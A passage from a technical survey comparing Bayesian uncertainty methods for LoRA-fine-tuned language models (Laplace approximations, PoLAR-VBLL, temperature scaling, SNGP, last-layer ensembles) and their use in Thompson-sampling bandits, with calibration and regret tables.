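| Winogrande-medium | 23.0 | 22.6 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.4 | 11.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 16.1 | 15.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| BoolQ | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

With the evidence prior, the last-layer Laplace approximation removed almost none of the overconfidence on Winogrande-medium. With the validation prior, its calibration error on that dataset fell to 3.8%, lower than that of the full set of adapters. The uncorrected model was about equally miscalibrated in both experiments (23.0% and 24.9%), so most of the improvement must come from the prior scale. The last layer also had a lower error than the full set of adapters on ARC-Challenge (5.6% against 7.5%), although temperature scaling did better than both (4.6%). The last-layer and full-adapter approximations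 each had the lower error on three of the six datasets.

The evidence can choose badly because it never measures accuracy on new questions. Under the Laplace approximation, the prior variance that maximises it satisfies

s² = ‖θ‖² / γ

where θ contains the fitted weights and γ is the effective number of directions that the training data determine. Both come from the training set, which the model may have fitted almost perfectly. The search itself may also have contributed, since Yang and colleagues ran 100 gradient steps for the evidence and 1,000 for the validation loss.

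The adapters do a little better on NLL. With the validation prior, NLL averages 0.57 over the six datasets for all adapters, 0.61 for the last layer and 0.60 for temperature scaling, so the last layer has no advantage over temperature scaling on average. The adapters do at least slightly better than the last layer on every dataset, so the variance from the earlier layers probably carries some information that a single temperature does not.

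In this experiment, "last layer" means that only the output layer's adapter is uncertain, while the layer's pretrained weights stay fixed. Up to a constant factor, the adapter adds bₖᵀAφ to the logit of answer k, where bₖ is a row of B written as a column. The derivative with respect to bₖ is Aφ, which compresses 4,096 features into eight numbers. The derivative with respect to A contains every feature, but multiplied by the entries of bₖ, which start at zero. If these entries stay small, the variance depends mainly on eight combinations of the features. A Bayesian linear head with a separate uncertain weight for every feature could distinguish more inputs.

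Tuning the prior on validation data did not always correct the last layer's calibration. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on RoBERTa-base, an older and much smaller language model. On a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the calibration error was 22.8% without correction, 16.4% with the last-layer approximation, 5.8% with temperature scaling and 5.5% with the approximation over all adapters. The all-adapter approximation had a lower error than the last-layer one on all six RoBERTa tasks. This may be because a wider prior adds little variance in directions that the training data already determine. RoBERTa-base has only 768 features, so its training data may leave fewer directions undetermined than Llama's do.

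Yang and colleagues also took the Llama model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and tested it on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The table gives the calibration error in percent.

| Subject | Evidence: last layer | Evidence: all adapters | Validation: temperature | Validation: last layer | Validation: all adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 30.3 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 12.6 | 14.5 |
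| Engineering | 39.7 | 25.5 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| Law | 33.6 | 24.7 | 22.7 | 15.7 | 23.9 |
| Health | 33.5 | 17.9 | 17.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 |

The adapter-level approximation does better than the last-layer one in every subject with the evidence prior, but the result reverses in every subject with the validation prior. Besides using a different prior scale, the validation-prior experiment chose the stage of training with the best validation accuracy, which reduced the uncorrected model's error on health questions from 34.2% to 23.2%. The reported variation between runs is zero for both Laplace methods, which suggests a single run, so small differences such as the one on engineering are weak evidence.

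None of the methods handled the shift well. Giving each of four options a probability of 25% gives an NLL of 1.39. On the law questions, every method with a validation prior or temperature did worse, including the last layer at 1.49 and all adapters at 1.68.

### Training the head and the backbone together

Xiang and colleagues propose PoLAR-VBLL, a last-layer method that replaces LoRA with PoLAR. PoLAR writes each adapter as UΛVᵀ, where the columns of U and of V are orthonormal. An adapter that uses only one or two directions can give the last layer similar features for different inputs, and PoLAR discourages this. The last layer is variational, with 4,096 uncertain weights for each answer, a full covariance matrix for those weights and a prior variance of 1. Training alternates between updating the adapters and updating the last layer, using the same bound on the marginal likelihood as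 VBLL. An optional final step replaces the learned covariance with a Laplace approximation around the learned weights.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the same six datasets and tested the version trained on OpenBookQA on other questions. The table gives calibration error in percent. Both Laplace columns use PoLAR adapters, and the last column includes the final Laplace step.

| Test set | TFB: last layer | TFB: all adapters | Laplace: last layer | Laplace: all adapters | BLoB | PoLAR-VBLL |
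|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 12.3 | 5.9 | 15.1 | 15.2 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Winogrande-medium | 8.0 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 3.8 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 4.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| BoolQ | 3.1 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| *OpenBookQA to:* | | | | | | |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.9 | 5.1 | 9.5 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
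| ARC-Easy | 5.4 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Chemistry | 18.8 | 17.8 | 14.9 | 11.5 | 13.2 | 10.3 |
| Physics | 20.7 | 15.8 | 13.8 | 16.1 | 11.3 | 11.1 |

TFB gives the clearest sign that the earlier layers matter. In eight of the ten tests, noise in all the adapters led to a lower error than noise in the last layer. TFB searches for the noise level by rule rather than fixing it in advance, so an unadjusted prior scale is less likely to explain this result than it is with Laplace. But the extra noise lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 80.7% on Winogrande-medium and from 88.3% to 86.8% on OpenBookQA.

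Xiang and colleagues write that restricting Laplace to the last layer makes calibration substantially worse, but on the familiar datasets it is much worse only on Winogrande-medium. Applying Laplace to all adapters has a clearer advantage in NLL on the chemistry and physics questions (1.18 and 1.20, compared with 1.42 and 1.46 for the last layer). The paper's implementation notes describe a diagonal curvature matrix and a prior variance fixed at 1. Yang and colleagues had found that diagonal approximations did not consistently improve calibration, so the comparison uses a weak version of both Laplace methods.

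PoLAR-VBLL has the lowest error in every row except Winogrande-medium, although several of its advantages are smaller than the variation between runs. Its accuracy is also among the highest. A last-layer posterior can thus match or beat adapter-level ones, and PoLAR-VBLL takes about a seventh of BLoB's prediction time.

PoLAR-VBLL and the last-layer Laplace method both use PoLAR adapters and end with a Laplace approximation at the last layer, so the main difference is that PoLAR-VBLL trains the head and the backbone together. PoLAR-VBLL's error is lower in all ten tests, for example 3.9% against 15.1% on Winogrande-small.

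The results support the combination of joint training and a recomputed covariance more than either alone. Xiang and colleagues also state that PoLAR-VBLL without its final Laplace step is better calibrated than last-layer Laplace on every dataset, but in their table its calibration error is higher on Winogrande-medium (8.8% against 8.3%), BoolQ, chemistry and physics. Adding the Laplace step reduced the error on Winogrande-medium to 3.8%. The comparison does not include temperature scaling, which might have removed some of the same overconfidence.

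### How much temperature scaling achieves

Samplawski and colleagues object that these datasets are poor tests of Bayesian fine-tuning because fine-tuning barely improves a recent model on most of them. Qwen3-8B, for example, answers 91.2% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly before fine-tuning and 91.8% after. Choosing a posterior is then a computationally intensive way to recalibrate a model that could already answer most of the questions.

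They added datasets on which fine-tuning helps more. On SLAKE, which has yes/no questions about radiology images, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 78.9% to 89.2%. On SymbolicRegressionQA, where the model must pick which of four formulas produced a graph, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 96.6%. They also included MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, where accuracy hardly changed. The table gives the NLL for Qwen3 models with 8 billion weights.

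| Dataset | Training examples | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature | BLoB | ScalaBL | TFB | Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Winogrande-small | 640 | 2.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Winogrande-large | 10,234 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
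| SLAKE | 1,681 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA | 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| MathVerse | 1,465 | 4.76 | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.07 | 3.18 | 1.11 |

Temperature scaling is close to the best method in every row. Fine-tuning has plenty of room to improve performance on SLAKE and SymbolicRegressionQA, yet a posterior shows almost no advantage there, so the objection is broader than Samplawski and colleagues' point about the standard datasets. The amount of training data matters more, because ordinary LoRA is only slightly overconfident when trained on about 10,000 examples.

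The effect of data size is partly due to repetition. Each model trained for 5,000 steps on four examples at a time, which amounts to about 31 passes over Winogrande-small but only two over Winogrande-large. Stopping earlier might have prevented some of the overconfidence that the methods then corrected.

Temperature scaling also had 30,164 validation questions for Winogrande, about 47 times as many as the small training set. A developer with only 640 labelled examples would not have that much validation data. The other validation sets are more realistic, with 355 questions for SLAKE and 299 for ARC-Challenge.

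Even with 30,000 validation questions, temperature scaling left a calibration error of 12.6% on Winogrande-small. If answers with large logit gaps are hardly more accurate than answers with small gaps, no single temperature can calibrate both groups.

A simple calculation supports this explanation. A classifier that is right 76% of the time, as the fine-tuned model was on Winogrande-small, could state 76% confidence on every question. Its NLL would be

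−0.76 log 0.76 − 0.24 log 0.24 ≈ 0.55

which is lower than every score in that row of the table. Yang and colleagues' results on the same dataset are similar. At their 67% accuracy, constant confidence gives 0.63, while temperature scaling and both validation-tuned Laplace methods scored between 0.66 and 0.68. Only the adapters with the evidence prior did better, at 0.60. A constant confidence cannot rank errors at all, so most of the large improvements in NLL on this dataset reflect the removal of overconfidence and tell us little about whether a method identifies wrong answers.

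Averaging over weights can improve a model's accuracy when training data are scarce, which temperature scaling cannot do. On MathVerse, ScalaBL answered 58.4% of the questions correctly, a deep ensemble 57.1% and BLoB 56.9%, compared with 51.3% for ordinary LoRA.

Samplawski and colleagues also tested the SLAKE model on increasingly noisy images. At the strongest noise, with a standard deviation of 128 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, ordinary LoRA remained confident in its wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA gave much more spread-out probabilities. Temperature scaling was again competitive. However, the test measured entropy only on misclassified images, and a temperature above 1 raises entropy on correct answers too, so the results don't show whether any method was better at distinguishing wrong answers from correct ones. The Bayesian methods had a clearer advantage when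 their uncertainty was used to choose which examples to label.

The benchmark's results weaken the case for computing an adapter-level posterior when calibration is the only goal. The benchmark does not test a last-layer method, but a last-layer posterior would have to beat the same low-compute baseline.

### Generated text

All the results so far involve choosing between a few fixed answers. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) extended adapter-level uncertainty to language modelling and mathematical reasoning, in models of up to 30 billion weights. For each thin matrix, they learn a distribution over a much smaller random matrix and project samples from it up to full size. A *normalising flow*, an invertible function that reshapes a Gaussian, allows this distribution to be non-Gaussian. The method adds about 420,000 parameters and makes training take about 1.2 times as long.

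Lin and colleagues report reductions of up to 84% in calibration error and 76% in negative log-likelihood relative to standard LoRA. These are the best results across several kinds of task, so they do not show how much the method helps with generated text. The training also uses label smoothing, which sets target probabilities slightly below 100% and reduces confidence without any posterior.

During text generation, ten sampled adapters need ten passes for every token, and each sample needs its own stored attention values for the text so far. A last-layer method avoids both, but its head must now cover the full vocabulary. With 4,096 features and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ten sampled heads take about 4 billion multiplications per token, compared with about 7 billion for one pass through a 7-billion-weight model. Sampling the last layer still takes much less computation than ten full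 passes, but the extra computation is no longer negligible.

### Layer, prior scale and training

The prior scale and other implementation details can matter more than the choice of layer. Yang and colleagues' Laplace-LoRA had a calibration error of 5.4% or 3.4% on ARC-Easy with Llama-2-7B, depending on how they set the prior. Xiang and colleagues report 33.3% for the same method, model and dataset. Samplawski and colleagues found that Laplace-LoRA had an error of 43% on ARC-Challenge with Qwen3-8B, where it was 88% accurate. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 12 of those 43 points, and at least 31 come from underconfidence. A variance that is too large everywhere would produce this result, although differences in the curvature approximation may also contribute.

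In a test that kept the adapter design fixed, the training method affected calibration more than the choice of layers did. On Winogrande-small with Llama-2-7B and PoLAR adapters, the calibration error was 14.6% for last-layer Laplace, 12.2% for Laplace over all adapters and 7.3% for PoLAR-VBLL, which trains the adapters and a Bayesian last layer jointly. Joint training also made the prior scale less important. Without the final Laplace step, PoLAR-VBLL's error stayed between 8.3% and 10.6% as the prior's standard deviation varied from 0.1 to 10.

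BLoB and PoLAR-VBLL both learn their uncertainty during fine-tuning, so training differences should affect this comparison less, though their adapters differ. With Llama-3.1-8B, PoLAR-VBLL's NLL was equal to or lower than BLoB's in eight of ten tests. With Llama-2-7B, BLoB had a lower NLL on three of four datasets, for example 0.50 against 0.63 on OpenBookQA, despite slightly lower accuracy. These results, the RoBERTa results and the TFB comparison together suggest that modeling uncertainty in the earlier layers sometimes helps, but the benefit depends on the model and is usually smaller than that of a well-chosen scale or better training.

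These comparisons use calibration error and NLL rather than AUROC for detecting errors. They therefore do not show whether ten passes through the model would place more of the errors among the most uncertain 5% of answers, which matters to a reviewer who can check only that many.

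## Inputs that the features cannot tell apart

A fine-tuned model can be well calibrated on familiar questions and still give an unfamiliar input the same features as a training example. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues call this *feature collapse* in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021). The three-weight network was a small example, because its backbone ignored the second input.

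Two other faults can leave unfamiliar inputs with too little uncertainty. The prior scale may be too small, in which case a larger one may fix the problem. In a *last-layer ensemble*, which has several linear heads on one backbone, the heads may learn nearly the same function, so their predictions match even on inputs whose features are very different from those of familiar inputs. Training the heads to differ can help. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis, Spadon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this problem from feature collapse, which happens in the backbone and can't be fixed by making the heads differ.

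### A limit on every last-layer score

Every last-layer score has the form u(x) = g(φ(x)), so it depends on the input x only through its features φ(x). The prior, the training data and the number of heads affect g. If φ(x) = φ(x′), then u(x) = u(x′) for any choice of head, apart from any sampling noise. The same is true of scores without a posterior, such as the distance from an input's features to those of the nearest training example. A posterior over the adapters or the whole network can give the two inputs different scores because it also varies the features.

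Features rarely coincide exactly, but near-coincidence has a similar effect. With fixed features and a Gaussian prior, the standard deviation √(φᵀSφ) is the length of the vector S^½φ, and S has no variance above s² in any direction. The triangle inequality then gives

|√v(x) − √v(x′)| ≤ s ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

With a prior scale s of 1, two inputs whose features are 0.1 apart have standard deviations that differ by at most 0.1. Raising s loosens this bound but hardly changes the variance in directions that the training data cover well.

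Collapse also limits the AUROC. Suppose that 40% of unfamiliar inputs have features distributed exactly like those of familiar inputs, and the other 60% are perfectly separable. The best possible score ranks the 60% correctly and the rest no better than chance, so its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

Giving different inputs similar features is often useful. It makes it easy for a classifier to give a question and its paraphrase the same answer, as it should. It is harmful when the right answers differ, or when one input has no right answer within the task. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a weather chatbot that receives a request about something else.

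### Why training merges inputs

An ordinary classification loss does not reward a backbone for keeping information that the labels do not require. To sort weather requests, the chatbot's backbone needs features that separate rain from wind, but not one for whether a request is about the weather, because every training request is.

Training the backbone together with a probabilistic last layer may not prevent this. *Deep kernel learning* feeds the features into a Gaussian process and trains both parts by maximising the marginal likelihood. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) points out that a neural-linear model is the special case with a linear kernel. VBLL with a trained backbone maximises a bound on the marginal likelihood, so it may have the same problem.

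The free energy is the negative log marginal likelihood, and it combines a data-fit term with half the log-determinant of C, the covariance of the labels. Ober and colleagues prove that if training can adjust the overall scale of the kernel and the noise, the data-fit term equals N/2 at the optimum, whatever the kernel. They conclude that training mainly reduces the log-determinant, which it can do by making the training inputs highly correlated. Van Amersfoort and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain feature collapse, since the determinant of the kernel matrix approaches zero as the features line up.

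The group that introduced deep kernel learning disputes this. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, point out that the best overall scale depends on the labels and on the rest of the kernel. Substituting it into the free energy gives, up to a constant,

(N/2) log( yᵀĈ⁻¹y / N ) + ½ log det Ĉ

where Ĉ is C divided by the overall scale. The labels still affect the first term. If the log-determinant decided the outcome alone, they argue, ordinary Gaussian processes would learn almost straight lines, and in practice they do not.

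A calculation with two training inputs supports part of each argument. Suppose each input has variance 1 in Ĉ before a noise variance of 0.1 is added, and the two inputs have correlation ρ. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.99 lowers the expression by 1.47 if both labels are 1, and raises it by 1.47 if the labels are 1 and −1. The objective therefore favours merging inputs with the same label and separating inputs with different labels, much as a classification loss does.

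Neither term of the objective includes unfamiliar inputs, so nothing in it keeps them separate from the training examples as training pulls those examples together. Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on two clusters of points in a plane. Without constraints, the network mapped the whole plane almost onto a line, and it placed a point from an unrelated region on top of one of the clusters.

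The response also does not address the experimental failures. On a one-dimensional problem with 200 examples, Ober and colleagues found that deep kernel learning produced a jagged curve and a worse fit than an ordinary network with the same backbone. The trained kernel treated almost all inputs as perfectly correlated. Training on small random batches reduced such overfitting on other datasets, and a fully Bayesian treatment of the network could avoid it.

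### Backbones that preserve distance

Liu and colleagues propose *SNGP*, short for spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, which changes both the head and the backbone. The head first passes the features through D random cosine functions:

c(x) = √(2/D) cos(Rφ(x) + b)

The entries of R and b are random and stay fixed. SNGP then fits an ordinary last-layer Laplace approximation to c(x), with D = 1,024 in the experiments. The dot product of c(x) and c(x′) approximates exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖²/2), so the variance depends on how far an input's features are from those of the training examples.

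This head cannot help if the features have already collapsed, so SNGP also constrains the backbone. Modern networks consist largely of *residual blocks*, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. Suppose that the corrections for two inputs never differ by more than α times the distance between the inputs, with α below 1. They can then cancel at most a fraction α of that distance, so at least 1 − α of it survives each block. Over m blocks,

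(1 − α)ᵐ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)ᵐ ‖x − x′‖

The lower bound rules out exact collapse, and the upper bound stops small changes to the input from moving the features too far. Liu and colleagues enforce the condition with *spectral normalisation*. After each training step, they estimate the largest singular value of each weight matrix and shrink the matrix if this value exceeds a chosen limit.

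The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With α = 0.5 and 12 blocks, the features need to keep only 1/4,096 of the original distance. The proof also assumes that there are as many features as input dimensions. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in the longer version of the work, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, that real networks usually reduce the dimension, which makes exact preservation impossible. They add that too strict a limit pushes each block towards copying its input, which makes the network less able to learn. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that in image networks SNGP leaves batch normalisation layers unconstrained, and that in trained networks these layers can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12.

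Language models add a difficulty because a reward head usually reads the features at a single position, such as the last token. The uncorrected path through the residual blocks carries only that token's own embedding, while information about the earlier text arrives through the corrections. Two prompts of the same length that end in the same token therefore start at distance zero at that position, and the lower bound does not guarantee that the head reads different features for them. A small difference between inputs can also be important, as when a genuine legal citation and an invented one differ by two digits.

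SNGP nevertheless worked well on a language task. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to sort chatbot requests into 150 types, then tested whether it could recognise requests that fit none of them. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Method | AUROC, out-of-scope requests | ECE | Milliseconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.897 | 0.024 | 10.4 |
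| Spectral normalisation only | 0.922 | 0.037 | 17.4 |
| Gaussian-process head only | 0.941 | 0.075 | 18.9 |
| SNGP | 0.969 | 0.014 | 17.4 |

Even without spectral normalisation, the new head accounts for more than half of the improvement in AUROC, so the unconstrained backbone had kept much of the relevant distinction. Adding spectral normalisation raised the AUROC by a further 0.028. A deep ensemble of ten networks had about the same calibration error as SNGP but took 84 milliseconds per request. SNGP's main practical drawback is that it constrains the backbone during training, so a developer cannot simply attach it to a finished reward model.

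The cosine head also has a finite number of weights, and enough data can determine all of them. In a toy regression by van Amersfoort and colleagues, SNGP was very uncertain in a gap between training points with 1,000 examples, but almost certain there with a million. Their alternative, *DUE*, keeps the constrained backbone and uses a Gaussian process built around a small set of learned reference points. It stayed uncertain in the gap in both cases.

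They also compared deep kernel methods with and without a distance-preserving backbone on CIFAR-10. The distance-preserving versions distinguished house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with AUROCs of 0.959 and 0.958, compared with 0.498 and 0.876 for the others. The two kinds of backbone also had different architectures, so distance preservation may not explain the whole gap. In Harrison and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network reached 0.946 on the same two image collections, which suggests that a plain classifier's features need not collapse so severely.

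### What more varied heads can repair

Gillis and colleagues tested how much a last-layer ensemble gains when its heads disagree more. With a frozen backbone, the cross-entropy loss is convex in a linear head's weights, so heads with different random starting weights tend towards the same solution. One remedy penalises heads whose weight vectors point in similar directions. Gillis and colleagues instead give each head a small hidden layer and penalise correlations between the activations of these layers, a method they call *cov-LLE*.

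They compared the ensembles with simpler scores on one frozen ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The ensembles had 32 heads and used mutual information as their score. The table gives the average AUROC on other photographs and on very different images (house numbers, handwritten digits and textures).

| Score | Other photographs | Very different images |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability from the ordinary network | 0.859 | 0.909 |
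| Plain heads | 0.812 | 0.858 |
| Heads with dissimilar weights | 0.843 | 0.892 |
| cov-LLE | 0.858 | 0.912 |
| Distance to the 50th-nearest training example | 0.887 | 0.934 |

The penalty on activations clearly improved the ensemble, but only enough to match the confidence of the ordinary network. The nearest-neighbour score did better with the same frozen features, so those features contained distinctions that the heads did not use. Comparing a last-layer posterior with nearest-neighbour distance is a helpful diagnostic in general. If the distance finds unfamiliar inputs that the posterior misses, the features have not fully collapsed and a better head may help.

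Sometimes the features do distinguish the inputs, and only the scoring rule hides the difference. Gillis and colleagues also fitted *orthonormal certificates*, directions along which the training features have very small components. An input is usually scored by the size of its component along these directions, but that size also grows with the length of its feature vector. Dividing by the length raised the AUROC on other photographs from 0.605 to 0.778 for the same ResNet-18. With another network, the same division lowered the AUROC on house numbers from 0.794 to 0.300, because the useful signal was in the length.

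More varied predictions did not help detect unfamiliar images when the backbone was weak. On a small image network with 81% accuracy, cov-LLE had about 170 times the prediction variance of an ensemble with dissimilar weights, and its calibration error was lower (0.090 versus 0.135). But its AUROC for detecting house numbers as unfamiliar was 0.605, compared with 0.679 for that ensemble and 0.723 for the ordinary network's confidence. Ten separately trained networks reached only 0.672, so varying the backbone did not solve the problem here either.

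The text experiment had a similar result. Gillis and colleagues froze DistilBERT, trained heads to recognise five newsgroup topics and treated five related topics as unfamiliar. Heads with dissimilar weights reached an AUROC of 0.773, and cov-LLE reached 0.752.

Gillis and colleagues conclude that the quality of the features matters more than whether the backbone preserves distance. Part of their evidence comes from networks trained to resist small malicious changes to images. With cov-LLE, these networks recognised house numbers with AUROCs of 0.893 to 0.919, compared with 0.946 for an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. However, this training mainly limits how far small changes can move the features. That corresponds to SNGP's upper bound, whereas collapse concerns the lower bound. The training also reduced accuracy from 95% to between 87% and 90%. When Gillis and colleagues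 added spectral normalisation and residual connections to the small image network, the AUROC of the heads with dissimilar weights rose from 0.676 to 0.737. Distance preservation may therefore still help, but it does not make up for weak features.

### Whether LoRA squeezes the features

Fine-tuning with LoRA could cause collapse in a model whose original features were good. Xiang and colleagues make this argument using the *stable rank* of the weight update ΔW:

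stable rank = ‖ΔW‖_F² / ‖ΔW‖₂² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value and the others follow in descending order. A rank-8 update with eight equal singular values has a stable rank of 8. If one singular value is 1 and the other seven are 0.275, the stable rank is only 1.53, although the ordinary rank is still 8.

Xiang and colleagues found an average stable rank across three datasets of about 1.53 for LoRA and 2.86 for PoLAR, the adapter with orthonormal directions that PoLAR-VBLL uses. They argue that LoRA's nearly rank-one updates project varied inputs into a narrow space, where a Bayesian last layer cannot separate them.

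That conclusion does not follow from the stable rank alone, because the layer applies W₀ + ΔW, not just ΔW. If W₀ is invertible, adding a rank-one matrix can erase at most one direction, so the other differences between inputs survive that layer, at least in principle. A large update could still make one direction dominate the activations, and the remaining differences would then shrink when the model rescales the features to a fixed length. Measuring the spread of the features before and after fine-tuning would show whether this happens.

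The performance results do not settle the question either, because they include no AUROC for recognising unfamiliar inputs. PoLAR also did not consistently improve calibration. When Xiang and colleagues replaced LoRA with PoLAR in BLoB and tested on unfamiliar exam questions, calibration error rose from 13.2% to 20.3% on chemistry and from 11.3% to 18.4% on physics. The replacement also cut the variational parameters per layer from 131,072 to 512, so the adapter type may not be responsible for the increase.

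### Pretrained features and earlier layers

Large pretrained models may suffer less from collapse than networks trained only to classify. Predicting the next token in many kinds of text requires information such as topic, language and style, and a new head can use whatever information remains in the final features. The BERT results fit this view, since changing the head alone recovered much of the missing signal. The DistilBERT results are less encouraging, because the heads separated related topics only moderately well even with a pretrained, frozen backbone.

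Reading activations from earlier layers may help when the final features have lost a distinction between inputs. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's, so the full activations at an earlier layer contain at least as much information about the input as those at a later layer.

Some evidence from image models supports this approach. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) measured the AUROC at each layer of a ResNet-18 and found that several intermediate layers consistently beat a score based on the logits. But its best-layer results depend on choosing the layer after seeing which inputs are unfamiliar. A deployed monitor can't do this, so the paper also proposes combining the responses of all the layers. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that intermediate layers carry varied and complementary signals, especially in CLIP,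 a model trained to match images with captions. The usefulness of each layer depended on the architecture, so a layer that works well in one model may not work well in another.

These results do not include an AUROC for any language model. A developer working with one would have to choose token positions as well as layers. A Bayesian linear head could use activations from several layers as its features. The model computes these activations anyway, but four layers of 4,096 activations would give a covariance matrix with 268 million entries, 16 times as many as for one layer. More directions in the feature space would also have no training data, so the prior scale would matter more. Earlier layers can encode formatting and other details that don't affect the right answer, so the head might flag many unusual inputs that the model handles correctly.

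## Choosing what to try or label next

When a system uses uncertainty to choose its own training data, an error in the posterior affects which data it collects, and those data shape the next posterior. Besides the ranking of inputs, the overall size of the variance and the correlations between predictions can matter here. None of the measures used so far accounts for those correlations.

### Thompson sampling

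The usual test problem is a *contextual bandit*. In each round, the learner sees a description of the situation, picks one of several actions and receives a reward. It never finds out what the other actions would have paid. *Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, uses random draws from the posterior to decide when to explore. With a last-layer posterior for each action, a round has four steps:

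1. Compute the features φ(x) of the situation.
2. Draw one set of last-layer weights for each action from that action's posterior.
3. Predict each action's reward with the drawn weights, and take the action with the highest prediction.
4. Observe the reward and update the posterior of the chosen action.

The learner picks each action with the posterior probability that it is the best one. Suppose a familiar action has an expected reward of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a rarely tried one has an expected reward of 1.0. The learner tries the second action in 42% of rounds if its standard deviation is 1, but only about once in 23,000 rounds if it is 0.05. Multiplying every variance by a constant can therefore determine whether the learner ever discovers a better action, even though it leaves an AUROC unchanged.

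Too much variance also hurts performance, because the learner keeps trying bad actions. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, add that Thompson sampling ignores how many rounds remain. In a portfolio task with only 3,713 rounds, many methods explored so much at the start that they had no time to benefit from what they learned.

### Neural-linear models in bandits

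Riquelme and colleagues compared many approximate posteriors for Thompson sampling. Their neural-linear learner retrains a small network every 20 rounds but updates the Bayesian regression on the network's last-layer features after every round.

They also designed the *wheel bandit*, in which exploration is essential. Each situation is a random point in a disc of radius 1, and there are five actions. The first action always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four give about 1.0, except in the ring beyond radius δ, where one of them gives about 50, depending on the quarter of the disc. At δ = 0.95, the ring covers just under 10% of the disc. A learner that always takes the first action has about 1.2 times the regret of one that chooses at random, because the random learner gets the large reward in a fifth of the rounds in the ring.

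The table gives regret as a percentage of the regret of random choice. In the Mushroom task, the learner decides whether to eat a mushroom. Statlog and Covertype are classification problems, and in Jester the learner recommends jokes.

| Method | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Jester | Wheel, δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no deliberate exploration | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 69.9 | 104.7 |
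| Ensemble of ten networks | 5.6 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 73.4 | 102.6 |
| Variational posterior over all weights | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 71.4 | 102.4 |
| Neural-linear | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 75.4 | 11.4 |
| Bayesian linear regression, no network | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 61.9 | 10.7 |

On the wheel bandit, the ensemble and the variational posterior over all the weights were no better than random choice, while the neural-linear model had about a ninth of their regret. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's members mostly agreed on the safe action because large rewards were rare. Bayesian regression accounts for each reward exactly and immediately, whereas a variational posterior needs many gradient steps and the learner has to act before the posterior has converged.

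They checked this explanation by applying the variational method to a linear model, where the best mean-field posterior has an exact formula. More training steps reduced the regret, but the method never caught up with the exact mean-field solution. The number of training steps mattered far more than the difference between the mean-field and exact posteriors. The neural-linear model's advantage is therefore evidence for fast, exact updates, but it does not show that uncertainty about the features is unimportant.

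Linear regression without a network did just as well on the wheel task, which therefore tests exploration much more than features. Linear regression also had the best average rank across the benchmark, although it did clearly worse on Statlog and Covertype, which need a non-linear model. When Riquelme and colleagues tuned the neural-linear method on Statlog, its regret on the wheel rose from 11.4 to 36.0, although they call the method remarkably easy to tune.

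Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, found a stronger dependence on tuning. They used tabular datasets with gaps in the training data, which Foong and colleagues had used to test other posteriors. These gaps resemble situations that a bandit learner has not yet tried. Both an ordinarily trained network and Bayesian regression on its features failed badly on the same two datasets, and training the backbone on the marginal likelihood with a penalty on large weights did even worse.

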